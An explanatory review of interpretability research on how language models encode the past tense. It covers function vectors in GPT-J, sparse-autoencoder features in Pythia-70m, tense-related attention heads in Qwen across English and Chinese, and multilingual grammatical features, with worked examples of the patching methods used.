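When the vector was added at layer 9 of GPT-J's 28 layers, in a prompt containing a single verb and no examples, the model gave the correct past form for 19.7% of the verbs it got right with ten examples. This was the lowest score of the six tasks examined most closely. Adding each attention head's output at that head's own layer worked better for past tense, so part of the weakness came from adding all the outputs at one layer.

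The same vector often did better in ordinary sentences, partly because a past form anywhere in the next five tokens counted toward the score. The table shows how often GPT-J produced the past form of the verb x.

| Text before the prediction | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| The word "x", means | 0.0% | 49.3% |
| When I think of the word "x", it usually means | 0.1% | 67.2% |
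| When I think of x, I usually | 0.7% | 16.1% |
| A story about looking up "x" in a dictionary | 0.0% | 55.8% |
| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | 0.0% | 57.2% |

Other models and methods gave higher figures. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023) reports present-to-past accuracy of 1% to 3% without examples, 74% to 88% with a vector and 92% to 96% with examples. In the preprint *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) subtracted average activations on prompts without examples from those on prompts with examples, and reached 82% to 98% with the resulting vectors on six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. These are the best results over many layers and vector strengths, and the prompts mention the past tense, so the models could do part of the task without the vector. Even so, the finding that a single vector can trigger the conversion is now well replicated,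 and no longer rests on Merullo and colleagues' 7.8%, which was too weak to establish it alone.

The function vector is probably not the same as o_past. Function vectors work best when added in the early and middle layers and have almost no effect near the end, where o_past acts. If a function vector worked like the vector (0, 3) in the toy example, it should still work when added late. Todd and colleagues conclude that it triggers further computation in later layers. Heads in the middle of the network may signal which conversion the prompt calls for, and later feed-forward layers may then carry it out with something like o_past. Neither paper tests this link.

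Decoding the vectors into words suggests that they do more than promote past forms. The GPT-J vector decodes to the past-tense verbs "received", "changed", "killed" and "answered". Todd and colleagues built another vector to match the original's 100 most likely words, but it scored only 4.4%, and one built to match the whole vocabulary scored 6.8%. Nadaf's past-tense vectors decode to fragments such as "deo" and "aber" even where they steer the model with over 90% accuracy. The two papers extract their vectors differently, which may explain why only Todd and colleagues found readable verbs.

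Todd and colleagues also use antonyms to argue that function vectors can't be fixed offsets. If adding v turned "big" into "small" and "small" into "big", adding it twice would change nothing, so v would have to be zero. Yet their antonym vector works. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) includes the corresponding task for tense, in which the model must produce "went" after "go" and "go" after "went". A vector that converted verbs in both directions could not be a fixed offset either. Converting only "go" to "went" can't show whether a vector is a fixed offset, because a fixed offset could in principle do that too.

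### Telling a task from a tense

A function vector for "give the past form of this word" differs from a feature that marks a clause as past. After "Yesterday the water", a feature for past clauses should make "was" more likely than "is", even though there is no verb to convert. In a list that pairs "go" with "went", the model has to produce the past form, but no clause places an event in the past.

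Researchers can distinguish a feature for past clauses from a function vector by where each appears in the text. The feature could be active at many words of a story about last year. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that function vectors tend to be effective only when researchers take them from the colon just before the answer. That pattern fits a temporary instruction better than a lasting record of when events happened.

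One of the sentences in the table, "The word 'walk' means", is a present-tense clause about a word, and adding the function vector makes GPT-J write "walked" after it. This counts as success on the task, but it doesn't show that the model now treats the sentence as being about the past. To show that, researchers would have to let the model keep writing and check whether the new verbs it produced were also in the past tense.

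The vector o_past is harder to classify because its source prompts contain "Today" and "Yesterday". The model could produce "abolished" by following the pattern of the example, or because a past verb normally follows "Yesterday I" in English text. The random-word test shows that o_past can push a present form towards its past form without either cue, but it doesn't show which cue produced the vector in the original prompt. Comparing a vector taken from "Yesterday I" with no example before it to one taken from a bare list of verb pairs would help to distinguish the two explanations.

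## A small model's features for the past tense

A vector such as o_past is the whole output of a feed-forward layer, so it can carry several kinds of information at once. Sparse autoencoders split activations into smaller parts that researchers can inspect and alter separately. In spring 2024, a post on the forum LessWrong described an experiment with sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70m, a six-layer model with about 70 million parameters. The experiment used a method from a March 2024 paper. *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, listed the result by about 21 April.

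About 1,000 of the model's roughly 590,000 features were enough to reproduce its preference for past-tense verbs on a set of ten prompts. It is less clear that these are features for the past tense, since the ones the experimenter identified individually detect the words "was" and "is".

### Ten pairs of prompts and 123 verbs

The two prompts in each pair differed in one word, as in "While the teacher was talking, the student" and "While the teacher is talking, the student". The first requires a past form such as "walked", and the second a present form such as "walks". The experimenter found it hard to write a short template that allowed only one tense, and settled on the progressive, in which the auxiliary verb determines the tense of the next verb.

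To measure the model's preference, the experimenter took 123 verbs whose past and present forms are both single tokens and compared their logits at "student":

L = sum of the logits of the past forms − sum of the logits of the present forms

With this many verbs, the oddities of any one verb matter little. However, L doesn't show whether the model would write a past-tense verb next, because an adverb such as "quietly" could have a higher logit than all 123 past forms. L also mixes the effect of "was" with any general tendency the model has toward past forms, so the experimenter needed a baseline for comparison.

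### Estimating the effect of every feature

The autoencoders came from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024). Each of Pythia's six layers has three: one for the attention output, one for the feed-forward output and one for the residual stream after the layer. Each autoencoder has 32,768 features, so the 18 autoencoders have 589,824 in total.

Marks and colleagues first inserted the autoencoders into the running model. They found that the autoencoders' errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, so leaving them out would change the model's behaviour. With the errors added back, the output stays the same, but researchers can now change the strength of each feature separately.

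Patching each feature's strength from the "is" prompt into the "was" prompt would take a separate run for every feature. Attribution patching estimates all the effects on L together:

estimated effect = gradient of L × (strength on the "is" prompt − strength on the "was" prompt)

The gradient is the rate at which L changes as the feature's strength increases, measured on the "was" prompt. A single backward pass, the same calculation that developers use in training, gives the gradient for every feature. The strengths come from one ordinary run on each prompt, so this takes three passes through the model instead of hundreds of thousands.

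Suppose a feature has a strength of 3 on the "was" prompt and 0 on the "is" prompt, and the gradient is 0.4. The estimated effect is 0.4 × (0 − 3) = −1.2. Replacing the 3 with 0 should lower L by 1.2, so the feature supports the past tense. A feature with the same strength on both prompts has an estimated effect of zero. This includes every feature at the words "While the teacher", because the two prompts are identical up to that point.

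The estimate assumes that L changes linearly with a feature's strength, so it can be badly wrong. Suppose L rises by 0.6 for each unit of strength up to 2 and then stays flat. Lowering the strength from 3 to 0 would reduce L by 1.2, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero.

Marks and colleagues found the estimates accurate for most features, but too small in the first feed-forward layer and the early residual stream. In their own experiments, they used a version that needs more computation because it takes the gradient at ten evenly spaced points between the two activations. In the invented example, seven of the ten points lie on the slope, so the average gradient is 0.42 and the estimate is −1.26, close to the true value. The tense experiment ranked features by attribution patching, so some early features may rank lower than they should.

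Attribution patching also works for other measures, such as a probe's output, which researchers have used to look for tense features shared between languages.

### How much a set of features recovers

The experimenter ranked the features by estimated effect, from those that most supported the past tense to those that most opposed it. The next step was to keep the top features at their "was" values and give all the others their values from the "is" prompt. This replacement is called resample-ablation. The experimenter repeated it for sets of different sizes and computed the faithfulness of each set C:

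F(C) = (L(C) − L(∅)) / (L(M) − L(∅))

L(M) is the score of the intact model on the "was" prompts, L(C) is the score when only the features in C keep their "was" values, and L(∅) is the score when none do. Faithfulness is 0 when C recovers nothing and 1 when it fully recovers the model's score.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that L(M) is 150 and L(∅) is −30. If a set of features produces an L(C) of 96, its faithfulness is (96 + 30) / (150 + 30) = 126/180 = 0.7. Dividing every L by 123 to get an average per verb would not change the result. If the autoencoders' errors keep their "was" values throughout, the baseline already includes their contribution, so the score can leave out information about tense that the features don't capture.

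About 1,000 features gave a faithfulness of 1. Larger sets scored above 1, and the score came back down only when the last thousand or so features were added. The experimenter attributes this to the larger sets containing the helpful features while the harmful ones are still ablated. In the invented example, an L(C) of 186 gives a faithfulness of 1.2, so the set favours past forms more strongly than the intact model does.

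With 1,000 features, the curve reaches 1 while still rising, before most of the features that oppose the past tense have been included. This smaller set produces the same overall preference as the full model, but not necessarily by the same computation, since the full model has more features that favour the past tense and more that oppose it.

Comparing the 1,000 features with all 590,000 makes the set look smaller than it is. Most features are at zero on any given token, and one that is at zero on both prompts can't affect the difference between them. A fairer comparison would use only the features whose strength differs between the prompts, which must be far fewer than 590,000. But the 1,000 features may represent fewer than 1,000 separate properties, because the same information passes through several layers and each autoencoder learned its own features for it. An even split would give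 each autoencoder about 56 features.

Marks and colleagues had already used the method on grammatical number in the same model, with prompts such as "The parents", after which the verb should be "are" rather than "is". In their tests, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half. A node was a feature or an error term at a particular position in the prompt, so the count isn't directly comparable with the 1,000 features for tense. But the comparison with neurons suggests that the autoencoders find more useful units than the model's own neurons. The tense experiment didn't include such a comparison.

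Marks and colleagues also took two precautions that would have strengthened the tense result. They measured faithfulness on prompts they hadn't used to choose the features, and only from layer 2 upwards (counting from 0), because the earliest layers mostly handle particular words. The write-up of the tense experiment mentions no separate test prompts, so some of the 1,000 features may matter only for its ten sentences. They also ran the reverse test, removing the chosen nodes and keeping everything else. Removing only a few eliminated the model's performance. The tense experiment lacks this test, so it provides evidence that the 1,000 features are sufficient for the preference, but not that the model needs them.

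### Two detectors for the same word

Faithfulness dropped sharply at around the first ten features in the ranking, to a level where the model was more likely to choose present-tense verbs. Two features in the layer-0 feed-forward layer caused the drop, and two others in the same layer reversed it.

The experimenter looked up these features on Neuronpedia, a website with a page for each feature in a large collection of autoencoders. One of the harmful features was active on "was", and the other on "is" and, more weakly, on other forms of "be". The two that repaired the damage were active on the same two words. The table leaves out the weak activity and shows the result after adding the harmful pair to the set but before adding the repairing pair.

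| Feature in layer 0 | Active on | "Was" prompt | "Is" prompt | During the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22678 (harmful) | was | on | off | on |
| 22466 (harmful) | is | off | on | off |
| 1620 (repairing) | was | on | off | off |
| 4259 (repairing) | is | off | on | on |

During the drop, a detector for "was" and a detector for "is" are both fully active at the same token. No real sentence produces this combination, so later layers may respond to it strangely. The experimenter suspected that the two detectors for each word are strongly correlated, but left measuring the correlation for later.

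The conflict alone doesn't explain why the score fell instead of stopping somewhere in the middle. The two harmful features ranked near the top because attribution patching estimated that they would help. If the estimates were right and the effects added up, including these features could only have raised the score. Their effects must therefore depend on what the other detectors are doing, which can't be captured by estimating one feature at a time. The drop also occurred in the layer where Marks and colleagues had found attribution patching inaccurate, although they reported that it underestimated effects, not that it got their direction wrong.

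The drop disappeared when the experimenter used zero-ablation, which sets the features outside the chosen set to zero instead of to their "is" values. The prompt contains "was", so the "is" detectors are already off or nearly off, and zero-ablation leaves them off. Any "was" detector outside the set is missing, but no active "is" detector counteracts the one inside it. The lowest faithfulness under zero-ablation was 0.

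The experimenter still preferred resample-ablation, because setting so many features to zero disturbed the model more and made the rest of the curve messier. Both prompts indicate that the subject is singular and that a verb may come next. The preference is reasonable because resample-ablation keeps this shared information and changes only what differs between the prompts, while zero-ablation removes the shared information as well. For grammatical number, Marks and colleagues used a third option, replacing each excluded feature with its average strength at that position across the dataset.

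### What the first layer can represent

The four features look like detectors for particular words, and Pythia's design makes other explanations unlikely. In many transformers, the feed-forward layer receives the output of the attention heads in the same layer, but Marks and colleagues note that in Pythia, a layer's attention heads don't affect its feed-forward output. The first feed-forward layer therefore receives only the current token's vector, so its output at "was" is the same in every sentence.

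A feature in that layer can't distinguish the "was" in "While the teacher was talking" from the "was" in "If I was rich". It could respond to many past forms if their token vectors have something in common, but not to the tense of a clause. The experimenter reached a similar view from the features' behaviour and described detectors at this depth as an additional embedding, meaning a second lookup of the token's vector.

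Feature 28596 in the same layer may be another duplicate. Neuronpedia labels it 'occurrences of the word "was"'. The language model gpt-4o-mini wrote that label, and the site gives no score for its accuracy.

### From "was" to "student"

Only attention can carry the difference between "was" and "is" to the position of "student". The experimenter compared the effects of features at each position to find the layer where this happens. In the early layers, the most important residual-stream features were at the auxiliary verb. At layer 3, the fourth of the six, attention heads moved the information to the final position. The experimenter suspected that by this point the model has detected that a verb should follow, but didn't test this.

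The attention layers also had slight effects at the auxiliary verb and the comma, so part of the information may take an indirect route. These figures are averages over all 32,768 features at each point in the network, so a few strong features in an earlier attention layer could be hidden among thousands of inactive ones, as the experimenter acknowledged. Patching the attention heads individually would show more reliably which ones carry the tense information and when.

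### Labels for features

If the 1,000 features include one for past tense in general, it should be in a later layer than the four detectors. One candidate on Neuronpedia is feature 28530, in the residual stream after layer 1. It is active on about 1% of tokens, and gpt-4o-mini labelled it "past tense forms of verbs". The experimenter did not single it out, so there is no evidence that it matters for these prompts.

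The label of feature 28530 also needs careful interpretation. Goel, Kauvar and Turner explain that researchers read the texts on which a feature is most active and also use the logit lens to find the tokens that its direction makes more likely. For this feature, those tokens include fragments such as "rika" and "ges", while "ed" is among the tokens that become less likely. If the label is right, the feature detects that the current word is a past form but doesn't directly promote a past form as the next word, so other features would have to do that.

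Labels can also make a feature that detects a single word look like a tense feature. Neuronpedia shows two machine-written labels for one feature in GPT-2 small, "specific verbs in the past tense" and 'instances of the verb "was" in various contexts', and a list on the site includes it under "Is/Was tokens". The tokens the feature promotes include "supposed" and "definitely", which often come after "was" but have nothing to do with other past-tense verbs. The narrower label therefore seems more likely to be right.

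A stricter way to check labels is to remove features based on what they seem to represent and see whether the model changes as expected. Marks and colleagues did this with a classifier built on Pythia-70m, which they trained to distinguish professors' biographies from nurses'. All the professors in the training data were male and all the nurses female, so the classifier could succeed by recognising gender. They then inspected the 67 features the classifier relied on and removed 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On a balanced set of biographies, accuracy for profession rose from 62% to 88.5%, while the classifier's agreement with gender fell from 87% to 54%, close to chance.

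The same approach would work for tense. A researcher could remove every feature that seems to detect "was" or "is" and then test the model on "While the teacher talked, the student". If the model still preferred past-tense verbs, some of the remaining features would have to handle other past forms. If it lost the preference, the removed features would have to do more than detect "was" or "is".

### A test with both words in the prompt

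The experimenter conceded that the original prompts require no knowledge of tense beyond the rule that verbs after "was" go in the past. The proposed fix was to insert a present-tense relative clause between the two clauses, as in "While the teacher was talking to a man who is ill, the student".

This would catch a model that copies the tense of the nearest auxiliary verb, because that verb is now "is". It would not catch the rule that worried the experimenter, which is to predict the past tense whenever "was" appears. The other prompt in the pair would be "While the teacher is talking to a man who is ill, the student", so "was" would still appear only where the correct answer is past. To rule out that shortcut, both prompts must contain both "is" and "was", and the relative clause must appear in more than one place. The table shows four such prompts and the tense that each shortcut would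 predict.

| Prompt, ending in "the student" | Correct tense | Past if "was" appears anywhere | Nearest auxiliary | First auxiliary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the teacher was talking to a man who is ill, | past | past | present | past |
| While the teacher is talking to a man who was ill, | present | past | past | present |
| While the teacher who is ill was talking, | past | past | past | present |
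| While the teacher who was ill is talking, | present | past | present | past |

Each shortcut gets two of the four prompts wrong, so a model that gets all four right must have connected the auxiliary verb to the correct clause. The next step would be to check whether the 1,000 features from the original experiment still recover the model's performance on these prompts. If they did, they would represent more than the presence of "was". If they didn't, the model might still represent the tense of a clause, but with features that weren't found with the simpler prompts.

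No one appears to have published this test for tense in Pythia-70m. The nearest evidence is on grammatical number. Marks and colleagues gave the same model prompts such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete", not the closer "managers". They found features that detect the number of the main subject, and others that detect the boundary of the relative clause and help carry the number past it. So it is plausible that even this small model can keep the tense of a main clause separate from that of a clause inside it. But the circuit they examined in detail had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21, so it leaves most of what the model does in those sentences unexplained.

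## Past-tense verbs in English and Chinese

In Pythia-70m, attention moved information about tense from "was" to the position where the model predicts the next verb, but the experiment did not identify individual heads. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) identified individual heads in Qwen2-0.5B-instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba with about half a billion parameters, in *The Same but Different*. They gave it the same task in English, which marks the past on the verb, and in Chinese, which doesn't.

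Researchers found two attention heads that favour past forms over present ones, mainly in English, and three that promote the right verb in both languages. Removing the last few feed-forward layers greatly reduced performance in English but barely affected it in Chinese. This difference may have less to do with tense than it seems, because the Chinese task only requires the model to repeat a word.

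### One task in two languages

The English prompts follow the template "Now I [verb]. Yesterday I also", as in "Now I visit. Yesterday I also", where the next word should be "visited". The Chinese prompts translate this word for word, as "*xianzai wo* [verb]. *zuotian wo ye*", and the correct next word is the same verb, unchanged. Zhang and colleagues took regular verbs from BIG-Bench, had native speakers check the translations, and kept the 62 verbs whose English forms and Chinese translation are each a single token in Qwen.

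Accuracy is the share of verbs for which the correct form gets a higher probability than the form in the other tense. It can't be computed for Chinese verbs, which have only one form. The top-answer rate is the share of verbs for which the model gives the correct word the highest probability of any word. The table gives accuracy, then the top-answer rate, for this template and for the reverse, "Yesterday I visited. Now I also", where the answer is "visit". BLOOM-560M is a small multilingual model.

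| Model and language | Now, then yesterday | Yesterday, then now |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 96.8%, 58.1% | 69.4%, 24.2% |
| Qwen, Chinese | –, 25.9% | –, 21.0% |
| BLOOM, English | 90.3%, 80.7% | 51.6%, 37.1% |
| BLOOM, Chinese | –, 12.9% | –, 1.6% |

BLOOM did so badly in Chinese that Zhang and colleagues used Qwen for tense instead. Even Qwen got 16 of the 62 verbs right (26%), which is low for a task that only requires copying.

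Qwen's English scores generally favour past forms. The past form scored higher after "Yesterday I also" for 60 verbs, but the present form scored higher after "Now I also" for only 43. The context still affects the scores, because the higher-scoring form changed with the prompt for at least 41 verbs.

However, a model could succeed on both templates without responding to time, by always switching to the form that the first sentence did not use. Prompts such as "Yesterday I visited. Yesterday I also", where the correct form stays the same, would expose this shortcut.

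### Path patching

Replacing an attention head's output also changes everything that later layers compute from it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced path patching, which restricts the change to chosen routes through the network.

Suppose that after "Now I visit. Yesterday I also", the logit of "visited" is 4 higher than the logit of "visit". Head A adds 1 of this directly, and a later head B adds the other 3 in response to A's output. Replacing A's output with its output on the reverse prompt removes both contributions, so the difference falls to 0. The difference falls to 3 if the replacement reaches only the final logits, while B still receives A's original output, and to 1 if it reaches only B. Researchers usually begin with the heads that affect the logits directly and then work backwards to the heads that feed them.

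Zhang and colleagues used path patching for tense only in English, because the measurement depends on two prompts with different correct answers. In Chinese, the correct answer is the same verb after "now" and after "yesterday", so the difference between the two logits is always zero, whatever the researcher replaces.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, developed the technique into a test of whether a set of routes explains a behaviour. They feed the other prompt into every route outside the set and measure how much the output changes:

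proportion explained = 1 − (change from swapping the routes outside the set) / (change from swapping the whole prompt)

If swapping the whole prompt changes the logit difference by 8 and swapping the routes outside the set changes it by 2, the set explains 75%. A high score is hard to reach. In their own tests, a standard explanation of how a two-layer model repeats earlier text scored 28%, and 49% after they added more routes. Zhang and colleagues report no such score for tense, so it is unclear how much of Qwen's preference for past forms their findings explain.

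### Information flow routes

For Chinese, Zhang and colleagues needed a method that works on a single prompt, so they used the one from *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024). Ferrando and Voita developed it partly because patching results depend on the contrast a person chooses. In their example, a model should continue the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Earlier researchers had contrasted such prompts with ones where the first year ends in 01. The heads that mattered for the original prompts also mattered for these, since choosing a number above 01 still requires a comparison. When the first year ended in 00 instead, the heads responsible for the comparison became less important.

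Information flow routes measure how much each vector contributes wherever the model adds vectors together. For a vector z that is part of a sum y:

closeness of z = ‖y‖ − ‖z − y‖, or 0 if this is negative

importance of z = closeness of z / total closeness of all the vectors in the sum

Here ‖ ‖ means the sum of a vector's entries with minus signs ignored. Suppose the vectors (2, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 1) add up to (2, 2), whose length is 4. Their distances from the sum are 1, 3 and 4, so their closeness is 3, 1 and 0, and their importance is 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The method starts from the final vector, works back through the network and keeps every connection whose importance exceeds a threshold. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at 0.03 and counted how often each head exceeded it.

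The drawback is that importance doesn't measure a head's effect on any particular choice of word. A head that writes a large vector unrelated to tense can pass the threshold, while a head that writes a small vector deciding between "visit" and "visited" may fall below it.

Zhang and colleagues first compared the languages on a task that works the same way in both. The model has to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a snack to" with "Mary". In BLOOM, the correlation between how often each head passed the threshold in English and in Chinese was 0.72. The correlation between this task and the tense task, both in English, was only 0.48, so how often a head passed the threshold depended more on the task than on the language.

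The paper gives no correlation for tense in Qwen. Some heads in the early layers were often active in both languages, but the overlap was much smaller in later layers. In Chinese, almost no heads in layers 19 and 20 were often active.

### Two heads that favour past forms

Path patching in English picked out heads 19.4 and 19.5, meaning heads 4 and 5 in layer 19. Qwen has 24 layers, numbered from 0, so both heads are near the end of the model. Using the unembedding matrix, Zhang and colleagues found that the heads promote "was", "were" and the past forms of verbs unrelated to the prompt. Head 19.4 was often active in English but not in Chinese.

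Neither result shows that the heads affect the prediction. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) raises the same doubt about four GPT-2 heads that consistently attend from verbs to their subjects, because this attention may be a by-product of the real mechanism.

Zhang and colleagues therefore set the output of both past-tense heads to zero. The correct past form kept roughly the same rank among all tokens in the vocabulary, unrelated past forms dropped slightly, and the present form of the verb rose by 83 places on average. They conclude that the heads suppress present forms. The heads do seem to suppress present forms more than they promote the correct past form.

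But ranks alone can't show that the heads suppress present forms. Suppose "visited" has a logit of 20, 83 unrelated past forms have a logit of 11, and "visit" has 10.5, and that the two heads add 1 to every past form and don't change present forms. Without the heads, "visited" falls to 19 and stays first, the unrelated past forms fall to 10, and "visit" climbs 83 places, although the heads never lowered its logit. Each unrelated past form drops by one place, which would also fit the slight drop that Zhang and colleagues report. Changes in the logits would help to show whether the heads lower present forms or raise past forms.

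Zhang and colleagues also call these heads crucial for completing the English task, which is hard to reconcile with the correct answer staying where it was. Other heads may compensate. *Interpretability in the Wild* removed all the main heads in GPT-2 small that copy "Mary" to the output in sentences like the one about the store. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. Zhang and colleagues don't report looking for backup heads in Qwen.

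The past-tense heads also promote Chinese verbs with the completion marker *le*, such as *jinxing le*, roughly "carried out". Since *le* marks aspect rather than tense, this suggests that the heads respond to something broader than English tense. But the reason may simply be that English past forms and verbs with *le* have similar columns in the unembedding matrix, so any vector that promotes one group also promotes the other. The next section covers features shared between languages, which are a more direct way to look for a common representation.

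Removing the two heads moved the correct Chinese verb up by about five places. That would make sense if the heads promote verbs with *le*, because these compete with the bare verb that the template requires.

### Three heads that copy the verb

A head that promotes past forms in general can't make the model write "visited" rather than "walked". To find the heads that supply the verb, Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly each head's output promotes the past and present forms of the verbs. Heads 21.3, 21.4 and 21.13 stood out. Zhang and colleagues call them copy heads, although they also promote other forms of the verb, words with similar spellings, synonyms and even antonyms.

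The table shows how the average rank changed after each ablation.

| Heads removed | Correct English past form | English present form | Chinese verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past-tense heads (19.4, 19.5) | almost unchanged | up 83 | up 5 |
| Copy heads (21.3, 21.4, 21.13) | down 142 | down 221 | down 202 |

After the copy heads were removed, the top tokens in English were still mostly past forms, but of other verbs, which suggests that partly different heads handle the tense and the choice of verb. Zhang and colleagues attribute the smaller drop in the past forms to the past-tense heads, which were still active. They also concluded from individual examples that the verb's meaning is not entirely separate from its tense.

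These are all zero-ablations, so part of the fall may come from general disruption. Removing other heads from the same layers would show how much.

### The late feed-forward layers

Merullo and colleagues found that late feed-forward layers in GPT-2 help turn a present form into a past one. Zhang and colleagues tested the corresponding layers in Qwen by setting their output to zero. In English, accuracy fell from 97.44% to 47.44%, about the level expected from guessing between two forms, and the top-answer rate fell from 58.06% to 17.74%. In Chinese, the top-answer rate fell only from 25.08% to 24.19%.

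The past-tense heads come before the removed layers, so they were still active when accuracy collapsed. Their contribution is evidently not enough to make the past form rank first. In one example, "visited" dropped by one place, while "visit", "visits" and two Chinese words for "visit" rose. The copy heads promote such words, so the late feed-forward layers may select the right form from these candidates.

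The paper gives slightly different figures in different places. It also reports English accuracy as 96.77%, which is 60 of 62 verbs. The figures 97.44% and 47.44% match 76 and 37 verbs out of 78, but no whole number out of 62, so this ablation may have used a larger set. The Chinese baseline appears as 25.81%, 25.9% and 25.08%. If 25.81% is correct, Qwen got 16 Chinese verbs right before the ablation and 15 after.

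The removed layers are 20 to 24 in the text but 20 to 23 in a caption. The caption is probably right, since layer 23 is the last. In an appendix, past forms also rise after the past-tense heads are removed, while in the main text the correct past form stays almost unchanged. Zhang and colleagues' 2024 preprint contains the same discrepancies. None of them comes close to explaining a drop of 50 percentage points.

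### Changing a word or repeating it

The Chinese task might survive the removal of the late feed-forward layers because its answer already appears in the prompt, while the English task requires a word that hasn't appeared yet. Merullo and colleagues had already shown, in English alone, that removing feed-forward layers does much less damage when the model can copy the answer from the prompt. The ablation results therefore don't establish that the late layers add English tense marking and have no role in Chinese.

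English verbs with the same present and past forms, such as "put" and "cut", would help separate the two explanations, but Zhang and colleagues excluded them by keeping only regular verbs. If Qwen still completed "Now I cut. Yesterday I also" correctly without its late feed-forward layers, the difference between the languages would come from changing the word, not from English as such. Another test could use a change unrelated to tense, such as "dog" to "dogs". If removing the layers did equal damage there, the layers would not be specific to tense.

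### Evidence from other models

No one appears to have repeated the tense experiment on a larger model. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*. They patched attention heads in models from five families, including BLOOM, Llama and Qwen, and compared 29 languages, but they studied agreement in the present tense, as in "I speak" and "she speaks".

They also worked around the lack of minimal pairs in languages like Chinese. They measure how much patching changes the correct answer's logit when two prompts share that answer, instead of measuring the difference between two answers' logits. The same measure would work for tense. A researcher could patch a head's output from the "yesterday" prompt into the "now" prompt and see whether the Chinese verb becomes more likely.

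Gidi and colleagues mapped how strongly each head affected the answer in each language, then compared the maps. The maps for languages that change the verb to match its subject were much more similar to each other than to the maps for languages that don't. The English map was more like those of the first group on prompts that require the ending "-s". This comparison within one language, which the tense experiment lacks, supports the broader claim that models use particular heads when the grammar requires a change of form. The evidence comes only from cases the models got right, on artificial prompts that name the verb and ask for its conjugation.

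Other work suggests that the past tense probably involves more than two heads. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) lists 12 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads for the basic version of its task and 55 for the past-tense version. These lists aren't directly comparable with the Qwen findings, where Zhang and colleagues singled out the heads with the largest effects.

Gidi and colleagues left out feed-forward layers, which they think may transform or amplify what the attention heads pass on. The evidence for the largest effect in the tense experiment, the fall in English accuracy from 97% to 47%, still comes from one small model.

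## Past-tense features shared between languages

The past-tense heads in Qwen also promoted Chinese verbs with *le*, but that may only reflect similar columns in the unembedding matrix. A more direct approach is to find the features that matter for the past tense in each language separately and count how many are the same. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) did this for two 8-billion-parameter models: Llama-3-8B, whose training text was over 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, which was designed for 23 languages.

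In both models, the features that best predicted a grammatical property in one language often did so in others too. Strengthening a single past-tense feature could also change a translation to the past tense. Most of the numbers, however, come from classifiers applied to the models' activations, not from the text the models write.

### From treebanks to lists of features

The sentences came from Universal Dependencies, a collection of texts with grammatical labels for every word. Brinkmann and colleagues used the 23 languages that Aya supports, which include Arabic, Hindi, Japanese and Turkish. They trained a separate probe for each property in each language, such as past tense in German, and kept only properties with labels in at least six languages.

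The probes read the residual stream after layer 16, in the middle of the network, where the researchers expected to find the most abstract properties. The input to each probe was the sum of the activations of all the tokens in a sentence. Each probe therefore classifies whole sentences and doesn't identify which word puts a sentence in the past. The sum also grows with the number of tokens. If every token added 0.1 to the score for "past" whatever its tense, a sentence of 10 tokens would get 1 and a sentence of 40 tokens would get 4. Longer sentences are more likely to contain a past form, so a probe could partly succeed by measuring length. Averaging the activations would have removed this length signal.

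At the same layer, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder for each model on 250 million tokens of the Pile, a mostly English collection of text. Each autoencoder has 32,768 features, eight times the number of entries in an activation. They chose a gated design, which calculates whether a feature is active separately from how strong it is. In an ordinary sparse autoencoder, the penalty that keeps most features at zero also makes the active ones too weak.

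The next step was to rank the features by their effect on each probe. The researchers used the ten-point version of attribution patching from *Sparse Feature Circuits*, with the probe's raw score as the measure. Because the probe is linear and reads the same layer as the autoencoder, a feature's effect has a simple form:

effect on the score = total strength of the feature over the sentence × (w · d)

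Here w is the probe's list of weights, d is the feature's direction, and w · d is the sum of the products of their matching entries. If w is (0.5, −0.2) and d is (1, 0), then w · d is 0.5. A feature with strengths of 2 and 4 on two tokens and 0 on the rest adds (2 + 4) × 0.5 = 3 to the score. This estimate is exact because no layers lie between these features and the probe's score, so removing the feature lowers the score by exactly 3.

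For the same reason, nothing the model does after layer 16 affects the ranking. A feature can rank first because the probe gives it a large weight, even if the model never uses it to choose a verb.

A few features accounted for most of the effect on each probe, and many others had small effects. The researchers kept the top 32 features for each property and language, about one in a thousand.

### The overlap between two lists

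To compare the lists, they used a measure called intersection over union:

overlap = number of features on both lists / number of features on at least one list

The overlap is the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features on the two lists of 32. It is therefore lower than the fraction of each list that is shared, which is the number of shared features divided by 32.

| Features on both lists | Features on at least one list | Overlap |
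|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 0% |
| 8 | 56 | 14% |
| 16 | 48 | 33% |
| 21 | 43 | 49% |
| 32 | 32 | 100% |

Brinkmann and colleagues report overlaps of up to 50%, which for two languages means 21 or 22 shared features out of 32. Overlap was higher for properties that more languages mark, such as grammatical number. The overlap for past tense appears only as a bar in a chart, so the 50% should not be taken as a figure for tense.

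They also don't explain how they combined more than two languages, which can change the result considerably. Suppose that 15 languages each have a list of 32 features, and that 16 features are on every list while the rest are each on only one. Any two lists overlap by 16/48, or 33%. But the 15 lists together contain 256 different features, so the overlap for the whole group is 16/256, or 6%.

Two random lists would share only 0.03 features on average, so the reported overlap is far above chance. However, features that are active in most sentences could rank highly for many probes, which would also produce overlap above chance. The overlap between different properties is therefore a better comparison. The sets of multilingual features for two properties overlapped by 13.9% on average, but this varied widely between pairs. Singular and masculine shared 40.6%, which the researchers attribute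 to words such as French *il* ("he") that mark both.

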